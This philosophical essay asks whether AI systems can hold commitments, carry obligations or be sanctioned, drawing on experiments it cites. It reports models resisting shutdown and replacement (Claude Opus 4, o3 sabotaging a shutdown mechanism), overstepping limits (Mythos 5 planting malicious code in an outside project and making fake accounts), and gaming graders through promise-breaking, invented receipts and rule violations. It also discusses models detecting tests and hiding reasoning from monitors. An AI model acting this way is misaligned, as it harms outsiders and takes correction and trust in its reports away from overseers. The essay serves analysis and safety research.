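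A man can be disposed to check his phone every few minutes without being committed to it. Being disposed to acquire the habit wouldn't make him committed either, since someone prone to addiction isn't thereby committed to taking drugs. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) quotes Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be ready "to be self-critical or to be accepting of criticism from another" after falling short. She must also be ready to try to do better. A woman can therefore be committed to fighting climate change while admitting that she does far too little about it.

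On this view, being open to criticism is part of having a commitment, but criticising an agent can't give it one. The openness also has to be selective, because a system that apologises whenever anyone complains is committed at most to agreeing with people. Fleig-Goldstein recalls that GPT-3, an early language model, would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, while the later GPT-4 kept answering 6.

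### Meta-reflection

Fleig-Goldstein wants a test for commitment that engineers can run without first finding out what an AI system believes or desires. The test uses the idea of resource-rationality from cognitive science. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy available to a system with the same constraints would do better at a given goal in a given environment. Constraints can be anything about the system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory, fatigue or a misleading instruction it has just read.

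Almost any behaviour is resource-rational if one counts enough constraints, so being resource-rational at one moment proves little unless the system stays that way when somebody changes the constraints. A chess program may use the best rule for a machine that can look five moves ahead. If it keeps that rule once it can look fifty moves ahead, it is no longer resource-rational. A system has an unbounded meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if "intervening on any of its constraints results in the system remaining resource-rational". It has a bounded capacity if this is true of only some of its constraints.

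Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment. It is sufficient because being committed to something means persisting when it gets harder and improving when one can, and a meta-reflective system does both. It is necessary because a system that gives up at the first difficulty has at most "a flimsy aspiration".

A commitment's strength depends on which constraints defeat it. One vegan eats meat only when she is starving on a desert island. Another eats it then and also at dinner parties, to be polite. The first has the stronger commitment, because the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the second vegan's. This ordering is only partial. If a third vegan eats meat only at restaurants that serve nothing else, and a fourth only to avoid awkwardness, neither set of constraints contains the other, so the theory doesn't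 rank their commitments.

It is also hard to tell a weak commitment to a rule from a strong commitment to a weaker rule. Suppose two people would both eat meat to survive, but only one thinks it would be wrong. Fleig-Goldstein proposes to distinguish them by relieving their constraints, for instance by training their willpower. The one who thinks it wrong might then refuse the meat, while the other would still eat it, because their rule always made an exception for survival.

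### An agent on a smaller budget

Suppose an AI agent is summarising a police archive. Its goal is to report as many claims as it can that the archive supports and none that it doesn't. It has drafted 20 claims, of which two are unsupported, though it doesn't know which. Fully checking a claim takes 4 units of computing time. The agent has 100 units available. It uses 80 to check every claim, drops the two unsupported ones and reports the other 18.

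The operator then cuts the budget to 40 units, so the agent can no longer check everything in full. It can also run a quick search, at 1 unit per claim, which finds claims that appear word for word in the archive. Suppose this search would confirm 12 of them.

| What the agent does with 40 units | Supported claims reported, on average | Unsupported claims reported, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the first ten in full, then prints the rest unchecked | 18 | 1 |
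| Checks ten in full and prints only those that pass | 9 | 0 |
| Searches for all 20, then checks five of the remaining eight in full | 15.75 | 0 |

An agent that keeps its old routine runs out of time halfway and breaks the norm. Printing only the claims that pass a full check follows the norm but needlessly drops most of the report. Searching first uses 20 units and leaves enough for five full checks, so the agent can report about 16 claims and leave out the three it couldn't check. If the operator then adds 12 units, the agent should check those three as well. An agent that adapted both to having less time and to having more would pass the test, at least for this constraint.

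The goal has to include reporting the supported claims, because an agent whose only goal was to avoid unsupported claims could succeed on any budget by submitting a blank page.

### Commitment or skill?

The agent might adapt in exactly the same way because it loses 50 points for every unsupported claim. Fleig-Goldstein discusses a similar case, a machine that recycles to gain people's trust so that it can deceive them later. On this view, the machine has a commitment to recycling, but a bounded one that serves its commitment to deceiving people. Removing the payoff would expose the bound. If the archive agent stopped checking as soon as nobody was monitoring it, its commitment would be weaker than that of an agent that carried on. Müller, in *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity*, describes the general difficulty that an agent may be competent at following ethical standards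 while those standards have little hold on it.

But removing payoffs reveals what an agent is ultimately after, and that may still be only a goal. A heroin addict may borrow when his money runs out, find another dealer when his is arrested, and take advantage when supplies improve. He has a meta-reflective capacity towards getting heroin, at least over a wide range of constraints. Yet he may hate the habit and reproach himself when he succeeds. By the standard that Fleig-Goldstein takes from Bilgrami, he isn't committed to heroin, so meta-reflection can't be sufficient for commitment.

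Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it ordered bread online whenever the bread box was empty, and so would probably accept that the addict has a kind of commitment too. On this view, there is no sharp line in nature between toasters and people, only weaker and stronger commitments to simpler and more complex ends. The view is consistent, but it gives up the connection with self-criticism that distinguished commitments from dispositions.

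One could restore the connection by also testing how an agent treats its own failures. The test could check whether the archive agent, on discovering that it has already reported an unsupported claim, corrects it before anyone notices, even if it loses points by doing so. It could also check whether the agent distinguishes between running out of time and skipping work it had time to do. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that an agent recognises an error as an error through meta-reflection. If so, testing directly for this recognition would give better evidence of commitment than resourcefulness alone.

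Even a real commitment does not by itself create an obligation. A burglar may be committed to his gang's code without being obliged to follow it. Fleig-Goldstein also holds that an agent without a strong enough commitment to the relevant norms is incompetent, and so not accountable for breaking them. Locking up such an agent or taking away its privileges could still make sense, but only to prevent harm, not because the agent deserved it. Hart's hardened swindler might then not be to blame for failing to pay his landlord, which is hard to believe.

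The proposal is more useful for sorting the failures of competent agents. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket, and if she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence. AI systems fail for stranger reasons, such as losing track of the middle of a long document. Fleig-Goldstein argues that people will have to decide afresh which of these reasons count as excuses, and suggests asking mainly whether the system could have overcome the limitation.

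### Agents without bodies, rules without agents

Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has the information those judgments require, and controls what it does. Some companies already meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions on moral grounds and get reasons in reply. List sees no reason why a moral agent could be made of people and procedures but not of electronics.

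One objection is that companies respond to moral reasons only because the people in them do. List answers that it doesn't matter how an agent comes by this ability, so long as it has it. That is right, but then companies show only that an agent needn't have a human body, not that an agent could respond to moral reasons with no human minds among its parts. List doesn't claim that existing AI systems can do this, and rejects holding them responsible merely because nobody else is, which would be like holding a hurricane responsible for the damage it does because no human is.

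Sanwoolu (2025) thinks that AI systems can't be moral agents in Kant's sense but can use Kant's rules. Kant's best-known test tells people to act only on maxims, the principles behind their actions, that they could will everyone to follow. Suppose you promised Toby $5,000 because he threatened you. "I will break my promises" fails the test, but "I will break promises I was forced to make" may pass. Sanwoolu argues that an AI system could apply the same test and that developers could hold it to the result. The system would then be morally constrained without being morally accountable. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she compares such a system to a child who copies honest adults before understanding why honesty matters.

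Choosing the maxim is the hard part. Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini about Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave his maxim as using the oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it. When she asked for alternatives, it suggested that he couldn't afford a better oven, and described this case as much harder to judge. She thinks language models' sensitivity to context can replace human judgment here. That may be true, but a model learns which words matter for producing a good answer, and those words needn't pick out the facts that matter morally. Even if the method works perfectly, it gives people a standard for judging the system's conduct without giving the system itself any obligations.

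### Values that somebody else instilled

Sanwoolu denies that AI systems are Kantian agents mainly because their rules come from outside, whereas Kant's moral agent gives the law to itself. If that is right, training could not bind a system in Korsgaard's sense, because the commitments that training produced would belong to the developers.

Upbringing shapes people too, which is a problem here as it is for Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about engineered robots. A woman whose parents praised her for telling the truth may grow up to be honest, and nobody thinks the honesty is really her parents'. List similarly argues that an adult is a separate agent whose parents aren't normally responsible for what she does. Nor did she choose honesty independently of her past, since any standard she might have used to choose it would have had a history too.

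A woman whose parents taught her to be honest can hold that value as her own because she can ask what is good about it, apply it to cases they never mentioned, and criticise them for cheating on their taxes. A man who grew up in a sect that punished every question may hold its doctrines just as firmly, but people hesitate to call them his own. By this standard, training that penalised a model for ever doubting its instructions would resemble the sect, while training that encouraged it to find fault with them, including by appeal to the values it had learned, would be closer to a decent upbringing.

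An operator can often give a language model a new character with a few lines of instructions, and the model may drop its earlier principles along with its name. Such principles may not be the model's own, just as a man who was honest only while someone kept telling him he was honest wouldn't have made honesty his own. This objection applies to some systems more than others, since developers can train a model to keep certain principles in any role.

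The other difference is more troubling for Kantians. A developer might be able to train one model that endorses kindness on reflection and another that endorses cruelty just as sincerely. Korsgaard would have to say that the cruel model is inconsistent because it values its own nature as a reflective agent but disregards the same nature in its victims. If that argument fails, each model is equally bound by what it endorses. A realist can admit that developers instilled every value in both models and still say that the cruel one ought to stop, provided it can see its victims' pain as a reason to stop.

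## Whether anything done to an AI system is a sanction

If a developer trained a model that sincerely endorsed cruelty, people would want to do more than tell it that it ought to stop. They could rate it badly, retrain it, shut it down, cut off its access to tools or take its money. Anyone who explains obligations by sanctions assumes that some response like these can sanction the system itself. Butlin and Viebahn likewise think that only something others can sanction can make an assertion.

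### Four conditions

The definition of a sanction contains the first three conditions below, and some accounts add the fourth:

1. Somebody imposes the consequence because of a breach.
2. The consequence is unwelcome to its target.
3. It falls on the same entity that committed the breach.
4. The target can grasp why it is happening.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, uses child soldiers to illustrate the condition that whoever is punished must understand why. Child soldiers make many of their own decisions in battle, often beyond their commanders' control. But Sparrow thinks nobody should punish them, because they don't fully understand what they have done and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. A child soldier would still be the one who fired the gun, and he would still not want to be locked up.

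The usual responses to misconduct by AI systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Response | For a breach? | Unwelcome? | Reaches the offender? | Can the offender grasp why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative user rating | Sometimes, but users also mark down dull answers | Only if the system minds criticism or low ratings | Rarely, since it mostly affects later models | Rarely, since the instance seldom sees it |
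| Retraining update | Sometimes, but the same procedure corrects innocent errors | Only if the system objects to being changed | Disputed | The update works whether or not it can |
| Shutdown | Sometimes, but developers also retire models that did nothing wrong | Perhaps, if the system tries to avoid it | Yes, if the offending instance is still running | Possibly, if somebody explains first |
| Loss of permissions | Yes, if it follows a finding of breach | If the agent's goals require them | Yes, if they belong to a lasting agent | Possibly, if somebody explains |
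| Seizure of funds | Yes, if a court orders it over a breach | If the agent's goals require money | Yes, unless the agent has moved the money | Possibly, if somebody explains |

Loss of permissions comes closest to an ordinary sanction. Blycha and colleagues propose that once someone has verified an agent's breach, everyone who deals with the agent should restrict its permissions in proportion to the breach, then restore its standing after it has put things right. Unlike an arbitrary restriction, this loss is a response to the breach.

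It is less clear that such measures would influence the agent. Blycha and colleagues say nobody knows whether disapproval from other AI agents changes an agent's later conduct. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that sanctioning Grok agents in a simulated town did not change their conduct, although one agent, which had been prompted towards crime, committed most of the offences. A penalty that fails to deter can still be a sanction, as it is for people who reoffend, but the failure is no evidence that the agent found the penalty unwelcome.

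### Whether a machine can be punished

Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom to hold responsible. If the weapon earned wages, an army could dock them for minor offences. It could restrain the weapon for worse ones, send shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it for a war crime.

Sparrow thinks these acts might satisfy people's desire for revenge but would not be punishment unless the machine suffered. He argues that frustrating its desires isn't enough, because a dead soldier's family would not accept that the weapon had been punished for its crime just because it could no longer play chess online. He adds that if we had really punished a machine and then discovered that a different weapon had dropped the bomb, we would feel that we had seriously wronged the innocent machine and owed it something. He doubts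 that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, armies would lose their main reason for building it, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

This is a demanding standard even for punishment, and a sanction may require less. If a court fines a company for something it didn't do, the company is owed its money back, even though the company itself doesn't suffer. But a fine also hurts the company's owners and staff, so the example shows only that a sanctioned entity need not itself suffer. It doesn't show that a sanction could exist if nobody stood to lose anything.

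People often cite John Danaher alongside Sparrow, but his objection in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* is different. Retribution means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve to, and they deserve it only if they acted with something like intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Danaher doubts that robots will have the mental capacities this requires. As robots do more harm, people will therefore want to punish somebody but often find nobody who deserves it. A robot could mind a penalty and still not deserve it, so this argument leaves open whether the penalty would be unwelcome.

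Danaher recalls a scene in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty's car breaks down and he thrashes it with a branch. People might get the same satisfaction from punishing robots, especially robots that look human. Danaher thinks that believers in retribution should not accept this satisfaction, because people would be tricking themselves into thinking they had found a culprit. Manufacturers might even design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved.

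In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley concedes that punishment strictly requires harm, but argues that there could still be good reasons to do the same things to robots that feel no pain. A future military robot could have "machine guilt", an internal state that records that it did wrong and how seriously, and causes it to revise its view of what it may do. Cogley argues that if harming human offenders is justified only because it teaches them, it would be better to teach robots without harm, and that if people want offenders to suffer for its own sake, the problem is that desire.

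Cogley gives a reasonable defence of the practice, but his robots would not be sanctioned in the sense used here unless something about the treatment was unwelcome to them. Cogley also asks why engineers shouldn't build a robot that revises itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. If that worked, the robot would need only correction.

### What an AI system could lose

Altehenger and Menges consider blame alone. They say that something can harm its target only if it causes bad experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or lowers the target's quality of life. They doubt that blame does any of these to AI systems:

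- Blame doesn't hurt the feelings of current systems, since they are probably not conscious.
- The systems may well have desires, but it would be too anthropomorphic to assume that blame generally frustrates them.
- It is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to have interests or a quality of life.

Altehenger and Menges call this reasoning sketchy and apply it only to AI systems of the present and foreseeable future. They infer that one common objection to blaming the innocent, that it unfairly harms them, may not apply to these systems.

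Even if blame can't frustrate an AI agent's desires, other responses can. An agent trying to organise a conference may be indifferent to being called dishonest, but it can't finish the job if somebody shuts it down. Arbel and colleagues therefore treat a sanction as something that, on balance, impedes an AI agent's goal. They think competent agents, conscious or not, will avoid such sanctions.

Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would penalise them. Arbel and colleagues reply that almost any goal requires resources, above all computing power. An agent that cares only about conferences still has a reason to keep the money that pays for its servers. This is a good reply for agents that plan far enough ahead to see that losing money would hinder their goals.

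It still doesn't show that losing the money is bad *for* the agent. A chess program chooses moves that avoid losing its queen, because losing it makes a win less likely, but nobody thinks the program is worse off when the queen is lost. Calling something "unwelcome" to an agent can mean that the agent acts to avoid it, or that it sets back the agent's interests. If "fear" in Austin's theory means only a tendency to avoid, then his theory requires only avoidance, but Sparrow's account of punishment and Butlin and Viebahn's account of assertion require more than avoidance.

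### Evidence about preferences and welfare

Researchers have begun to test what AI systems avoid. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked several Anthropic models what they most liked to discuss. They then let each model explore four virtual rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism and belittling remarks. In some runs the researchers attached costs and rewards to the model's choices.

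The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their behavior, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, models answered a wellbeing questionnaire differently when the researchers changed the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare at all. Their method assumes, among other things, that a model's choices reflect its own preferences and not a tendency to please people. Still, if a model consistently gave up rewards to avoid the room of criticism, criticism would be unwelcome to it in the sense that the model acts to avoid it.

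*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that language models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a "pain direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers have found in 25 models. The pattern responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. This is awkward for Altehenger and Menges, because repeatedly rejecting somebody's work is close to blaming them.

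Whether the pattern amounts to pain depends on what pain is. If pain is a felt quality, a model may have the pattern without feeling any pain. On some other theories, pain represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the subject, or commands the subject to protect part of its body. A model's internal state could play a similar role, although the model has no body to protect. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* leaves moral status aside and proposes practical tests, such as whether several measures of a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A response that reliably caused a state that passed these tests would be a better candidate for a sanction than one that only lowered a score.

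The evidence is more direct for shutdown. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where the company was about to take it offline and replace it, the model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical options. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Both models tried to avoid shutdown, though a model might do this only because it can't finish its task once it is off.

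Asking models about their welfare gives weaker evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model put the chance that it is a moral patient at 41%, compared with 24% for Claude Mythos. The estimate fell to between 15% and 35% when the model could also read internal documents and a draft of Anthropic's report on it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as though it had been trained how to answer them. Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain about its models' moral status, but it has let some of them end persistently abusive conversations in case they have welfare.

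If some AI systems have interests, people can impose genuine sanctions on them. People could also harm them without sanctioning them, for instance by insulting a model that had broken no rule. Altehenger and Menges could no longer assume that blaming an innocent system does it no harm, and Sparrow's worry about punishing the wrong machine would become a practical one. But having interests would not be enough to give a system obligations, since newborn babies have interests and no obligations.

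### One offender among 1,000 copies

A penalty also has to reach the right target. A model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so blaming them for a false statement seems misplaced. An instance acts, but it may be gone before anyone can respond, like the one that filed the false tip. An agent with memory can still be there weeks later with the same tasks, records and bank account, so it is the easiest of the three to sanction.

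Arbel and colleagues think the boundaries of an agent should follow its goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes or give her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter this pair, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

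The same problem arises for copies of an AI agent. Suppose an accountancy firm runs 1,000 copies, each with its own memory and each completing one tax return a day. With 30 working days left in the season, one copy invents a receipt to save time and completes an extra return. The firm discovers the invented receipt that evening and shuts the copy down.

If the copy's goal is to complete as many returns as possible itself, it has gained one return and lost 30. But if its goal is for the copies together to complete as many as possible, and the firm starts a replacement the next morning, the total is one return higher than it would have been, so the shutdown doesn't set back that goal.

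The firm could instead suspend all 1,000 copies for a day, and they would lose 1,000 returns in total. That is a heavy penalty if the copies share a goal. If each cares only about its own returns, the suspension only cancels the offender's gain, while the 999 copies that invented nothing each lose a return.

The other 999 copies have the same weights and would have invented the receipt if given the same client, but this disposition doesn't make them guilty of inventing it. Plenty of people would steal a wallet if they were alone with one, and nobody fines them unless they do. The shared disposition is a reason to retrain or inspect every copy, but for the 999 that would be a precaution rather than a sanction.

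The twins also show a limit of using goals to identify an offender. A tyrant can deter a dissident by threatening a sister the dissident loves, but this doesn't make her guilty of what the dissident publishes. Arbel and colleagues identify whom the law must penalise to change behaviour. Identifying who broke the norm also requires knowing which entity acted, and shared goals don't establish that.

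The goals may be hard to identify. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and agents can work with other companies' models or have their parts replaced one by one. When Palisade's researchers told models that the computer was hosting "the only copy of you", those that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The result is some evidence for that, but the models may also have been responding to a familiar kind of story about survival.

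To avoid settling these questions case by case, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its legal acts would require a digital certificate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that the law could confiscate the company's assets because they would be listed under its name. AI managers who wanted to keep those assets would have a reason to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that each surviving A-corp would come to behave like a single agent with coherent goals.

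If the 1,000 tax agents ran one A-corp, a court could fine the company for the false receipt without working out which copy had invented it. This makes the proposal practical, but the fine would affect the offending copy only indirectly, and that copy may already have been deleted. The company's human owners would also bear the loss, as a shipowner does when a court seizes a ship.

### Whether training is punishment

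In behavioural psychology, punishment is any consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less likely. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) uses this sense when it describes using people's disapproval to improve a model as punishment by operant conditioning, and asks whether the public would accept this as an outlet for their wish to punish. By that definition, a low score in training is punishment if it reduces the behaviour. But punishment in this sense does not require wrongdoing, since psychologists can punish a rat for pressing a lever.

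The case for counting training as a sanction is stronger when a developer gives a low score because the model broke a rule. The low score is then a response to a breach, and it changes conduct as fines and scoldings do. Training can also teach too narrow a lesson, as fines sometimes do with companies. Arbel and colleagues compare a model in training to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed.

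On the other hand, a fine leaves a thief's character unchanged and gives him a reason not to steal again. He can still pay it and go on stealing. A training update, by contrast, changes the numbers that produce the model's choices. Suppose surgeons operated on the thief while he slept, and he woke up with no wish to steal and no knowledge of the operation. He would be less dangerous, but it would be odd to say that he had been held accountable for the theft. One might even say that the surgeons had replaced him with a more honest person.

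Calling an update a replacement usually exaggerates its effect. A single low score usually changes a model's parameters very slightly, and people who are corrected also change without becoming someone else. Even over millions of small changes, there may be no point at which the old model ends and a new one begins. The better objection to calling training a sanction is that, unlike scolding a child, an update takes effect without the model having to notice or mind anything.

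A model might learn that its developer retrains models that misbehave, and behave well to avoid being retrained. Arbel and colleagues explain that an AI system could resist changes to its goals because, once they change, it will no longer pursue the ones it has now. For such a model, the prospect of retraining would work as a threat. But if the retraining succeeded, the resulting model would no longer have the goals that made retraining unwelcome, and might have nothing to regret.

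Anthropic's change to its training after the Philadelphia tip is even less like a sanction, because it affects only later instances. It is more like a school revising its lessons after a pupil has left than punishing that pupil.

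## Whether AI systems treat norms as reasons

A model that behaves well only to avoid retraining is giving in to a threat. To have an obligation in Darwall's sense, or a commitment in Bilgrami's, it must be able to treat the norm as a reason apart from any penalty. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether models do this.

### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else. He may think it wrong to cheat her, or he may just want people to trust his shop. On an ordinary day, either reason would lead him to charge her the same price. To learn more about his motive, one would have to change his circumstances.

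| Change | If he only avoids penalties | If he follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could ever find out | He overcharges the child | He charges her the usual price |
| A customer leaves a wallet behind, which has never happened before | He keeps it unless he expects trouble | He returns it, because similar reasons apply |
| The shop's owner offers a bonus for overcharging | He takes the bonus | He turns it down |
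| A customer complains | He gives in if the customer could hurt the business | He refunds a real overcharge but defends a fair price |

Researchers can test a model in the same ways, by observing what it does when nothing suggests it is being watched, in new situations, when a norm conflicts with a reward, and after a criticism it can answer.

A shopkeeper who passed every test could still be acting from fear. If he believes that God sees and punishes every fraud, he always thinks he is being watched, and a model that always suspects it is being tested is in a similar position. Good conduct also would not show that the shopkeeper or the model feels anything about the norm.

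A single lapse is also weak evidence that a model cannot treat norms as reasons. For Darwall, an obligation depends on an ability, and an agent can have an ability that it fails to use. A shopkeeper who takes the bonus still ought to be honest, because he could have been. The evidence is stronger if a model follows a norm only when something else also favours doing so.

### A promise to a supervisor

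A model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader that scores its answers in training rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might have realised it was being tested.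 In every case, the grader's preferences conflicted with somebody else's, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too.

For any behaviour *f*, they compared how often the two copies did it:

gap = R(grader favours *f*, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes *f*, leadership favours it),

where R is the rate of *f*. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the leadership, and zero if it ignores both.

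In one test, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

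The late version broke the promise about as often before it learned anything about the grader or the leadership as it did afterward. So the leadership's insistence on honesty made almost no difference when the grader favored finishing the task. The supervisor's claim to have the promise kept seems to have had little effect too. This is poor evidence of second-personal competence, the ability to act on another's demand because it is legitimate. It fits Austin's account of how agents respond to incentives, but it also suggests why incentives are a bad basis for a theory of duty, since the same sensitivity to the grader led one copy to keep its promise and the other to break it.

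The late version might have been better at recalling the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations for a similar trend in coding style, and found none adequate. It is harder to rule out that the model followed the grader's instructions because it treated the grader as an authority, without wanting high scores. The measure would give the same result in either case. Because these versions had no safety training, the experiment is evidence about what rewards alone can produce, rather than about how released models behave.

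### A fine that lowered compliance

A penalty can also weaken a norm a model already follows. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier for an invented company. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. The company's legal department had added a note that state regulation now required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000.

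When the note mentioned no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. The rate fell to 34% when the note mentioned a $2,400 fine and an audit was unlikely, and returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

The arithmetic explains the pattern. If *p* is the chance of a fine, breaking the rule saves 2,400 − 2,400*p* dollars on average under the small fine, which is a gain unless the fine is certain. Under the large fine it saves 2,400 − 7,200*p*, which is a loss once *p* exceeds one third. But this calculation can't explain why the model complied before anyone had mentioned a fine, when the rule alone seems to have been enough. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as the price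 of extra time.

This counts against the idea that AI systems can follow rules only because of sanctions, though it doesn't refute Austin, who was defining duty, not predicting who would comply. It is also what one would expect if a model can mistake a fine for a fee. But Gemini may have taken the weak enforcement as a sign that the company didn't care much about the rule, especially since it had instructions to be cost-conscious.

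Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, chose a certified supplier every time, with or without the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues liken such models to people who obey a law because they accept the authority behind it. But a model that obeyed any instruction containing the word "requires", even one from an intruder, would get the same score. When the note merely stated that the regulation existed and mentioned the small fine, an employee's plea about an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model, including the steadiest.

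In 96% of 6,743 violations, the models mentioned the regulation and still recommended an uncertified supplier. Many treated the rule as one consideration to weigh against the savings. For Darwall, this is how one treats good advice, not an obligation. Plenty of human buyers would do the same, though, and they would still be in the wrong.

### Saying that an attack would do harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and made fake accounts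 to press for approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. If it had believed this on good grounds, it would have had an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that possibility by replaying the incident offline. Long tasks involve more text than a model can handle at once, so the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

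With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run where it carried on. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Facts about the victim changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct, whereas an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A realist would hope for roughly the reverse, since the danger to the maintainer was the reason for the prohibition. The result is also a problem for inferring obligations from a model's ability to explain what is wrong with an act, because Mythos 5 had that ability and it made no difference in this task.

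The comparison between Mythos 5 and a weak-willed person is imperfect because the model gave its answers and launched its attacks in separate runs. A man who admits that he shouldn't drive home drunk, and then does, still has the obligation, and his admission makes his conduct worse. But he makes the judgment and ignores it on the same evening. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model may not have made any judgment during the attack that it could override.

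Another explanation is that the model recognized that the replay was a simulation and attacked because nobody could get hurt. The researchers left out the newer GPT-6 Astra because it suspected a simulation too often. This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model had answered that a real person would suffer.

The model's excuses were also suspiciously one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, even though human programmers routinely use such assistants. The researchers call this pattern a form of motivated reasoning.

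People who rationalise usually care a little about the norm they are breaking, or they wouldn't bother with an excuse. The attacking models showed at most limited signs of the same concern. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models raised no such worry to explain away.

### Models that suspect a test

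Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios that posed a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 made any attacks, but their reasoning differed in a way that attack counts alone don't show. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, which can stop even an agent that gives the norm no weight. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, as one would expect of an agent that treats the norm as a reason.

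But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. A model's written reasoning doesn't resolve this, because it can leave out what produced an action, and a model that suspects a test may also suspect that someone will read its reasoning.

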